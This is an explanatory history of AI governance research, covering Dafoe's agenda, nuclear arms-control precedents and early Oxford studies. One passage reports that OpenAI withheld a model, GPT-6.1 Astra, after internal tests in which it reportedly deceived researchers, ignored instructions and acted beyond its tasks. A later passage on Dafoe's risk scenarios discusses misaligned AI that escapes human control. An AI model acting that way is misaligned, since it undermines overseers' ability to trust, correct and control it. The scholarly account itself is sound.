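# The emergence of AI governance as a research field

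## What is AI governance research?

AI governance refers to the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and to the research on them. A few people at Oxford and Yale took up this research in the mid-2010s, and within a decade the field had university centres, think tanks, teams inside AI companies and an Oxford handbook. Its members come from political science, law, economics, philosophy and computer science, and many of them hope to influence the decisions they study.

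Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), wrote an early definition of the new field that later authors still repeat. His research agenda, *AI Governance*, defines the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems" (Dafoe, 2018). By advanced AI he meant systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018.

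Dafoe soon gave a broader definition in his 2019 lecture slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, which distinguished a descriptive and a normative sense of governance. Descriptively, governance is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, 2022), Dafoe applied both senses to AI and added "safe" to the normative qualities. He also stressed that governance is much more than what governments do, since it includes habits and norms from every part of society.

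The 2022 wording covers more than the 2018 wording. A hospital's rule for buying diagnostic software is clearly AI governance under the 2022 wording, but at most a marginal case under the 2018 one, because it has little effect on the transition to advanced AI. Dafoe's own interest had widened less than the term had. He kept the 2018 wording in the chapter as one description of the research field, and said that he would emphasise the challenges of much more advanced technology.

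The case for a separate field depends on how large that transition could be. Transformative AI is AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which later became the field's largest early funder, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or bigger. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary, Maas found half a dozen competing definitions, one of which requires a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth. He also pointed out that the concept has a practical weakness, because people may only recognize a system as transformative after it has spread through the economy, which is late to start writing rules.

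Some researchers also fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists care a great deal about even a small chance of extinction, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Researchers can work on AI governance without sharing these beliefs, and Dafoe said that his focus on extreme risks did not imply that they were likely. He focused on them partly because markets are less likely to deal with such risks unprompted.

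### One release decision, seen from five professions

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had not quite met the bar for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cited The Wall Street Journal's report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had set it.

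AI safety is the technical research on building systems that do not cause serious harm. If a model deceived its testers, an AI safety researcher would study the model itself. They would investigate why it deceived them, whether training rewarded the behaviour, whether further training could remove it, and whether the tests would still catch it in a model that had learned to behave well under observation.

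AI ethics deals with the moral and social effects of systems in use. A researcher in this field would start with the people the model affects, and ask which groups its errors would harm, who is responsible for the damage when it opens an app its user never mentioned, and who had a say in what "the bar" measures.

The company's compliance officer has a narrower set of concerns, which are whether a release would break the law in any country where OpenAI sells the product, whether it fits the company's written policies, and whether the records would satisfy an auditor. A legislator has to decide whether to make tests of this kind compulsory, for which developers, and with what penalty. Careful drafting matters because a statute's definitions determine whom it binds.

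A governance researcher would ask how the decision was made and whether it would come out the same way next time. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The researcher would also ask whether OpenAI would have held the model back if a rival had been about to launch something similar, and whether anyone outside the company could have checked its judgement. Law is one possible remedy, but a change in the company's board, an agreement between competitors or a professional norm might work better. Dafoe described the aim as ensuring that the people who build and use advanced AI have the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" to do so for humanity's benefit.

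These jobs overlap. Governance researchers rely on safety researchers' tests, and legislators rely on the work of both. Scholars also disagree about where the lines fall. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which covers bias, privacy and surveillance as well as catastrophic risk. They also count proposals for governing AI as safety research. They favour this broad definition because a discipline's boundary affects who collaborates with whom and whom politicians treat as an expert, so a boundary that excludes bias researchers also makes them less likely to be included in collaborations or consulted on policy. Dafoe's distinction, with safety as the technical side and governance as the institutional one, has the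 advantage of matching how most research groups divide the work.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted by keyword into safety, ethics or a mixture. About 83% of the links between authors stayed within one category. Only 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields, so contact between them depends on a small number of people. The separation is less clean than the 83% figure suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study also leaves out law journals and think-tank reports, where governance researchers often publish.

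### Two literatures under one name

A newcomer who searches for "AI governance" will find two bodies of writing that overlap but have different centres.

One strand of AI governance research, which includes Dafoe's agenda, is about extreme risks from advanced AI. Researchers in this strand worry about regimes that use AI to make themselves impossible to overthrow, war between great powers, AI systems that escape human control, and competition so intense that it erodes what people value. They typically study the leading developers and the most powerful states.

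The other is about the accountability of systems in use, such as a bank's credit model or a hospital's triage tool. *AI governance*, a 2023 review by Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues, defines the term as an organisation's rules, practices and processes for keeping its use of AI in line with its strategy, its values, the law and ethical principles. Their search of three databases found 1,071 articles, of which they kept 68. The earliest of these dated from 2017, the year of Dafoe's first draft, so the two literatures are about the same age. Sixty-one of the papers were conceptual and only three were empirical, so the literature at that point contained much advice on what organisations ought to do but little evidence on what worked.

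Later reviews describe the field similarly. *Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) organises the research by who governs, what they govern, when and how. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examines nine earlier reviews. It found that the most cited frameworks were the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and that the most common principles were transparency and accountability. Few of the nine reviews explained in detail how to put such principles into effect. Meanwhile, a profession has formed around the corporate sense of the term. The IAPP, an association that began with privacy officers, publishes a glossary for "AI governance professionals", *101 ai governance key terms for 2025*, which grew from 61 entries in 2023 to more than 100 in 2025.

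The two groups sometimes overlook each other's work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) names three general reviews of AI governance, all from the literature on responsible and organisational use. But both groups study the AI Act, and both are interested in audits, incident reports and company ethics boards. Dafoe himself argued against treating them as rivals, saying that work on pressing problems can often prepare for extreme ones. The following history mainly covers the first literature and discusses the second where the two overlap.

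### What the researchers do

*Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, is the most complete overview of work on extreme risks from AI. It groups the work by whether the researcher is trying to clarify the problem, identify options or make proposals.

Work that clarifies the problem tries to establish the facts on which any strategy depends. Some are technical, such as how soon advanced AI might arrive and how it might cause a catastrophe. Others concern the developers, such as how many there are, which countries they are in, and who supplies their chips. Still others are political, including what the public thinks of AI and which laws already apply to it. To help anticipate the future, researchers also build mathematical models and study older technologies, from nuclear weapons to genetically modified crops.

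Research that identifies options starts with the actors whose decisions matter. Maas distinguishes a lever, which is a tool such an actor can use, from a pathway, which is a way for others to influence how the actor uses it. In the Astra case, OpenAI's managers are key actors, and their power to withhold a model is a lever. Government regulation and pressure from OpenAI's employees would both be pathways to influence how the managers use it.

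The scheme ends with proposals. These include licences for developers, temporary pauses, new international bodies, and general advice on writing rules that will still work when the technology changes.

The three kinds depend on one another, and many policy disputes in the field are disputes about the first. People who share the same values can want different laws because they disagree about a technical forecast, such as whether advanced AI will come from training ever larger systems with ever more compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI; for training, researchers measure it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). If advanced AI requires ever more compute, few organisations can afford to attempt it and, as Maas notes, control of compute looks like the natural tool for a government. If it depends instead on a future scientific breakthrough,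 a small team with modest machines might develop it suddenly, and a rule about compute would not cover that team.

The review has limits as a guide to the field, most of which Maas states himself. He guesses that he captured at best 70% of the research, partly because much of the important work is never published. A history of the field based only on papers would miss that work too. He also found more organised work on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals. And he included studies of subjects such as nuclear treaties and electricity regulation whenever they offered a lesson for advanced AI, whether or not they were written with AI in mind. The review therefore covers research the field can use, not only research by its members.

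His preferred definition of advanced AI governance begins with "the study and shaping" of governance systems. The word "shaping" matters because much of this research is written with a particular reader in mind, perhaps a ministry or a laboratory, and a paper on licensing may be both analysis and advocacy.

### Timeline, 2014 to 2023

Most of these dates come from Dafoe's agenda and Maas's review.

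- **2014:** Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, publishes *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI that outstrips human ability.
- **2015:** Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark set out research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI.
- **June 2016:** Dario Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda for safety research.
- **July 2017:** Dafoe completes the first draft of his governance agenda.
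- **August 2018:** FHI's governance group releases version 1.0 of the agenda.
- **2019:** Georgetown University founds the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington.
- **2019:** The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopts non-binding principles on AI.
- **2021:** The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside FHI, becomes independent.
- **2022:** Dafoe's handbook chapter gives the field its broader definition.
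- **October 2023:** US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **November 2023:** The British government hosts the AI Safety Summit, with "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, as its subject.

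## Which older fields did AI governance borrow from?

AI governance borrowed ideas from arms control, technology policy, international relations and law. The people who began to study it in the 2010s were worried about systems that did not yet exist, so they looked for evidence in earlier technologies that had been both dangerous and valuable, above all nuclear energy and genetic engineering, and turned to the scholars who had worked on them. Some of the most attractive ideas, though, depended on properties of uranium that have no close equivalent in AI.

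### A plan to own the dangerous part of the atom

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered, and unanimously rejected, the most popular idea of the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check compliance.

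The consultants objected that a power programme and a bomb programme use much the same mines, plants and materials, so an inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what its operators intended. They cited an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments and accounts. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and without them the inspectors would soon know less than the people they had to catch. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start its own secret programme.

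The consultants proposed transferring ownership of the dangerous activities to an international Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power from "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it hard to use in a bomb. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine the Authority didn't run would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed.

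The consultants were right that uranium was indispensable, but they put too much hope in denaturing. They admitted that a country could remove the additive with great effort, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, he kept the Authority but added penalties and insisted that no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The order of events favoured the United States, because the Authority would survey the world's uranium early on, while the Americans would stop making bombs only once an adequate system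 of control was working. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own law, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan from going further.

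Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the talks would have failed for any of several reasons. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years and thought it gave them diplomatic leverage. Secrecy also left them badly informed. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196 bombs when the United States had about seven.

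Stalin had little interest in a deal either. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, the historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection in November 1946, but Holloway doesn't see this as a sign that he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

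### Why enemies might agree to limits

The next generation of arms control thinkers had more modest aims. They assumed both superpowers would keep nuclear weapons, and asked which limits each would want out of self-interest. The most widely used definition of arms control, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They wrote that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

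This claim was surprising at the time. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls that Americans in the 1950s regarded disarmament and military policy as separate, if not opposed, whereas Schelling and Halperin thought good military policy already included arms control. Their central concern was crisis stability. If each side can destroy the other's missiles on the ground and a crisis makes war look likely, a government that wants peace may still attack because it thinks it will otherwise be attacked. Both sides are safer if neither can disarm the other by striking first, so each has some reason to want its enemy's missiles to be hard to destroy.

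Deterrence theorists worry more about wars that start when an aggressor sees weakness and takes advantage of it. Restraint may encourage such a rival, and Jervis gives the example of Britain's attempts to conciliate Germany in the 1930s. He also notes that arms control made unprecedented progress when Mikhail Gorbachev liberalised the Soviet Union, which suggests that a rival's domestic politics can matter more than clever treaty design.

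Jervis's best-known contribution is an earlier article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond in kind, and all of them may end up with more weapons and less security. Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on the offence-defence balance (whether it is easier to attack or to defend) and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening its neighbours much. If states can tell the weapons apart, a peaceful state can also show its intentions by buying only defensive ones. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier and the weapons look alike, because peaceful states then have to arm in the same way as aggressors.

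AI does badly on Jervis's second test because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help an intruder break in, and a rival who sees only the data centre cannot tell which use its owner intends. It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence overall, and the answer may differ between, for example, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

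### Acting before the effects are known

Technology policy scholars had studied a dilemma of timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city that has built its suburbs around the car, for instance, would have to spend a lot to rely on cars less. Maas describes a version of this dilemma when he warns that people may recognise transformative AI only after it has spread through the economy.

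Collingridge had little faith that forecasts could resolve the dilemma he described. He recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and finding ways to detect mistakes early. Researchers on advanced AI accepted that the dilemma was real but relied more on foresight than he advised, partly because some of the outcomes they fear, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

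The standard example of early action is the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged riskier, and to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants.

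In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in California, Katja Grace examined whether the Asilomar episode showed scientists dealing with a distant danger in advance. She found that the risks they worried about were fairly immediate, because laboratories were ready to do the experiments. Asilomar is therefore better evidence that a profession can restrain itself for a short time than that it can prepare decades ahead. It also had advantages that AI lacks. Relatively few laboratories could do the work and many relied on one public funder, whereas large companies now pay for their own AI research. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

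In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely effects of new technologies. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its reports usually set out several options with their consequences instead of recommending one. It published about 750 studies, but critics complained that they often arrived too late to inform the relevant votes. Despite the office's careful neutrality, a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995, and Congress lost its main in-house source of long studies on technology.

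### How experts gain influence

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas offered an explanation of when governments listen to experts. He used the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When politicians face an unfamiliar technical problem, they may not know their own interests. A network that can explain the problem to them then has influence, especially once its members hold government jobs.

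Emanuel Adler applied the idea to arms control in the same issue of the journal *International Organization*. He traced how a small group of Americans, mostly at universities and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, worked out the theory of stable deterrence in the late 1950s. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, while others explained their ideas to Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The limits follow from Schelling's reasoning that a country has more reason to strike first if it expects its defences to stop a weakened counterattack.

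Adler's study is suggestive, but it cannot show that the experts caused the treaty. Both governments also wanted to avoid the cost of missile defences that might not work, and politicians tend to appoint experts whose advice they already like. The case still encouraged AI governance researchers, who later sought influence in a similar way, through research centres, government posts and meetings with foreign scientists. Like them, the arms controllers had little evidence to work from, since nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

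AI governance only partly fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Researchers who work on extreme risks share many beliefs and aims, but those who study bias or corporate accountability often disagree with them about which harms matter most. Politicians who consult the whole field will therefore hear more than one account of the problem.

### The first legal proposals

A few legal scholars wrote about AI risk before the field had a name. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis of Northwestern University took seriously the possibility that machines would surpass and threaten people. He opposed a ban, partly because no country could be sure that others were complying, and preferred that the US government fund research on "friendly" AI through expert panels, much as it funds medical research.

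Matthew Scherer thought that the government could regulate AI without banning it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), he pointed out that developers need little visible infrastructure, may be scattered across many countries, can combine components made by others, and may not understand how the finished system works. Each of these features makes it hard for a regulator to act before harm occurs, and courts usually act only afterward. Scherer proposed a voluntary scheme in which an agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies selling certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while everyone responsible for selling or using an uncertified system could be liable for the full damage, even without negligence.

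Ryan Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) guided policymakers through existing problems of fairness, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy, and job loss. Calo was sceptical about an AI apocalypse and warned that too much attention to it could distract from nearer harms. The disagreement between the two literatures had therefore appeared in legal scholarship before most of the field's institutions existed.

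### Testing the nuclear analogy

Nuclear history remained the favourite source of lessons. Grace's other case study of 2015 covered Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and spent years trying to keep the idea from the Nazis. He assigned a patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret and urged colleagues not to publish their results on fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Grace judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous, though his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

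Later researchers were more doubtful about secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and concluded that an AI developer could not count on a long secret lead in which to do safety research. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can worsen decisions within a government as well as damage trust between governments.

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 and drew nine lessons for powerful technologies. The most hopeful is that a crisis can turn a proposal that would normally seem naive into official policy, as when the United States adopted international control of atomic energy as its position in the 1946 Baruch Plan. But much of the support may be temporary or cynical, and technical experts need political skill to keep it. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the plan is a single case, in which one shock could have changed the result.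 They therefore put more weight on how people formed beliefs and made decisions than on the plan's failure.

Hatz systematically reviewed English-language studies that drew on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, followed up the references in what she found, and identified 43 studies. They dealt with the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions (including proposals for an AI agency modelled on those for atomic energy), and domestic safety rules. Earlier studies tended to focus on the 1940s, and more recent ones on later treaties and regulators.

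Hatz's main conclusion is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a reasonable defence, but almost any comparison would pass the test if similarities count as support for a policy and differences count as useful warnings. Hatz also excluded writers who discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so her sample favours people who thought the comparison worth making.

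The 1946 plan for atomic energy is hard to apply to AI because it depended on governments controlling the technology. In the 1940s they did, and the United States could offer to hand over plants that it owned. Private companies now build most advanced AI and sell it across the economy, so a government would have to regulate or take over those companies before it could promise much to a rival. Domestic precedents are more useful for regulating companies. Some of the studies in Hatz's review cover how countries license nuclear power stations and make their operators pay for accidents.

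Copying is a bigger problem. A country that steals a bomb design still has to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product. They can copy it at almost no cost, although running it widely still takes computing power. Hatz notes that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has no direct nuclear parallel. Controls on the materials needed to build a model do little once the model has leaked.

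Finally, the Authority's inspectors could treat any unauthorised uranium mine as a warning sign. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI, by contrast, depends on data, algorithms, electricity and chips, all of which have many harmless uses. Advanced chips are the closest counterpart to fissile material, but they give off no radiation and are harder to detect. Mauricio Baker is more optimistic in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that Hatz discusses. He argues that countries could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification was if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

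Some differences are more political than technical. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so it is harder to find a level at which rivals would be content to stop. After Hiroshima, people also knew how destructive nuclear weapons were, whereas they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even so, the Soviet Union rejected a plan it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is also in Hatz's review, conclude that rivals will take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

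## How did AI governance get a name and an agenda at Oxford?

Ord and Dafoe, who drew some of these nuclear lessons, both worked at FHI, the main early home of research on the politics of advanced AI. Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and for several years its small staff wrote mostly about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk. Sandberg recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

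Most of that book is about how a machine far more intelligent than people might behave and how people could control it. Dafoe later directed newcomers to four chapters on strategy, in which Bostrom asked how quickly an AI might improve itself, whether the leading project could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, what would happen if many advanced systems competed instead, and how to choose policies under such uncertainty. The answers depend on one another. If the improvement took days, no government would have time to respond and the first project might have no rivals, but over decades several countries would probably develop comparable systems, and the problem would look more like ordinary international politics.

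FHI opened a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre in 2016. Its researchers were beginning to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to adopt it. That year Dafoe, an assistant professor at Yale who had studied the causes of war and peace, started a Global Politics of AI Research Group there. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, which became GovAI in 2018.

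This sequence explains why sources disagree about GovAI's age. The history on GovAI's website gives 2018 and lists the Yale group and the Oxford programme as predecessors. In GovAI's 2025 annual report (GovAI, 2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, says it began ten years ago, which dates it from the Yale group. The move from Yale was also gradual. CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the notice for a Stanford talk that January, still lists Dafoe as a Yale professor with an FHI affiliation. That May, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduced him as the director of GovAI, where almost a dozen people worked.

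The name also took time to settle. Insiders had mostly called the subject "AI strategy", and Dafoe told Wiblin that "AI governance" and "AI politics" would also do. In the Stanford talk he used "AI governance" both for the whole problem and for one of its three parts. By August he had renamed that part "AI ideal governance", leaving "AI governance" free for the field. He thought interest had grown because of *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He said governance lagged about two years behind AI safety, probably because AI researchers noticed the problem before social scientists did.

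### What Dafoe asked

Dafoe's 53-page agenda consists mostly of questions. He wrote it to orient new researchers and addressed it to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He focused on extreme risks partly because of this readership. He also thought that people need more time to prepare for risks than for opportunities, and that many people mind a loss more than they value a gain.

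Dafoe asked his readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in fields such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research. Nobody knows which ability will come first, how to make it safe, or what the laboratory should do with it. He saw the task of AI governance as preparing good advice before that happened.

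He described four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** A ruler could use lie detection, cheap sensors and autonomous weapons to find and crush opponents. He would no longer depend on soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.
- **War between great powers.** A government might attack before a rival's new weapons were ready, or a crisis might escalate faster than people could manage.
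- **Misaligned superhuman AI.** Developers might build systems whose aims conflict with human values, and would be more likely to do so in a race, because safety work takes time.
- **Value erosion.** Even without a disaster, people who put their values first might keep losing ground to those who pursued only wealth and power, until little of what anyone cared about remained.

In each case, much of the harm would fall on people who did not cause it, including those in other countries and later generations. Dafoe argued that the right institutions could greatly reduce these risks and perhaps eliminate them, but he did not give his own estimate of how likely each risk was.

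He compared the field's three research clusters to parts of planning a city. The technical landscape corresponds to knowing the price and strength of steel, AI politics to dealing with residents and businesses who want different things, and AI ideal governance to having a master plan.

On the technical side, Dafoe wanted to know whether progress would be gradual or sudden. In one of his models of a sudden jump, the scarcest input limits progress, so progress equals min(X, Y, Z). Suppose X is algorithms, Y is computing hardware and Z is data. If Y and Z are both 1 but X is 0, progress is 0 until a breakthrough raises X to 1. Progress then jumps to 1 because the hardware and data are already there, and a government that tracked only hardware would get no warning.

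He also asked how much safety would cost. If developers could prevent catastrophe for 1% to 10% of the cost of building a system, ordinary regulation and market pressure might be enough. At 10% to 100%, the outcome would depend on whether companies had good incentives and learned caution from small accidents before a large one occurred. Above 100%, he said, the task would be like a moon landing without a test launch. Much of the disagreement about how strict AI policy should be comes from different estimates of this cost.

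The politics cluster covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. For the first two, Dafoe asked about unemployment, inequality, surveillance, and whether a few companies would capture most of the profits. For international security, he asked what could start a race between countries and how they might avoid or end it. He expected cooperation to be easier when the parties see a strong common interest and trust one another. He also expected it to be easier when they agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly, would lose little if the other side cheated, and would gain little by cheating themselves, but he judged that AI did badly on these four conditions. His hopes rested on a shared fear of disaster and on relations between China and the West, which he called relatively cooperative for an arms race but which have since worsened.

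Ideal governance was about what people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe asked which values different cultures share, and how a global institution could be strong enough to stop a dangerous project without becoming a tyranny. He saw a tension between autonomy and security, which might require central control or extensive surveillance of AI projects. He admitted that ideal governance was the least developed of the three clusters, both in his document and among researchers.

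### The first studies

FHI's researchers had already begun collecting evidence on some of these questions. In 2016 Katja Grace, Dafoe and three colleagues wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

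The survey is better evidence of researchers' opinions than of the future. Grace's team asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined answer was 122 years, although this should happen close to the time when machines can do every task. The team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The 2023 forecast for all tasks was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast, while the forecast for all occupations was 2116. Dafoe had warned that the 2016 respondents had no known skill at forecasting. But the results showed that some AI researchers, and not only philosophers, worried about extinction.

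In 2017 FHI held a workshop on criminal and hostile uses of AI. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), had 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin. It covered digital, physical and political security, looked about five years ahead, and used scenarios more than measurements. Its basic argument was that AI reduces the work each attack takes, so more people can carry out attacks, and against many more targets. For example, a fraudster who wants to write a convincing personal email must first spend time learning about the victim, and AI could do that work instead. The report also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that are harder to trace. It recommended that AI researchers think about misuse before they publish and learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often warn the software's maker before telling the public.

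Bostrom had dealt with publication more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought sharing code and scientific results was mostly good in the short run because it spreads the benefits. In the longer run, it could also keep competitors so close that a developer who paused for safety would lose the lead. Openness about safety methods did not have this drawback. His distinction between kinds of openness is still useful now that companies release the weights of powerful models, since a company can publish its safety tests without publishing the model.

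Bostrom next worked with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a colleague at FHI, on what good policy would look like if superintelligence were coming. People disagree too much about values to agree on a best outcome, so the three proposed a "vector field" approach, in which they asked which direction policy should move in from its current position. They argued, for example, that everyone should share in the benefits because everyone would bear the risk, and that governments should be able to act faster than usual. They also wanted the world to be able to stabilise itself if a technology proved too dangerous. The approach makes agreement easier, but it gives little help when two directions conflict, as speed and careful deliberation often do.

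Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI in 2018 through the polling company YouGov and published the results in January 2019. About 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that robots and AI require careful management. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. The expert survey set a higher bar, so the two forecasts are not directly comparable. According to GovAI's 2019 annual report, Zhang later found that despite agreeing on careful management, people disagreed about particular rules for facial recognition, social media and autonomous weapons.

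In the year that report covers, a core team of seven took up several more of Dafoe's questions. Garfinkel and Dafoe used simple models of invasions and cyberattacks to show that as both sides invest more, the offence-defence balance shifts first towards the attacker and later towards the defender. This suggests that an AI tool could make the world more dangerous when it is new and safer once it is common. In another article, Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to sorting AI risks only into accidents and misuse. They added a third category, structural risk, because competition can push careful, well-meaning people into dangerous choices.

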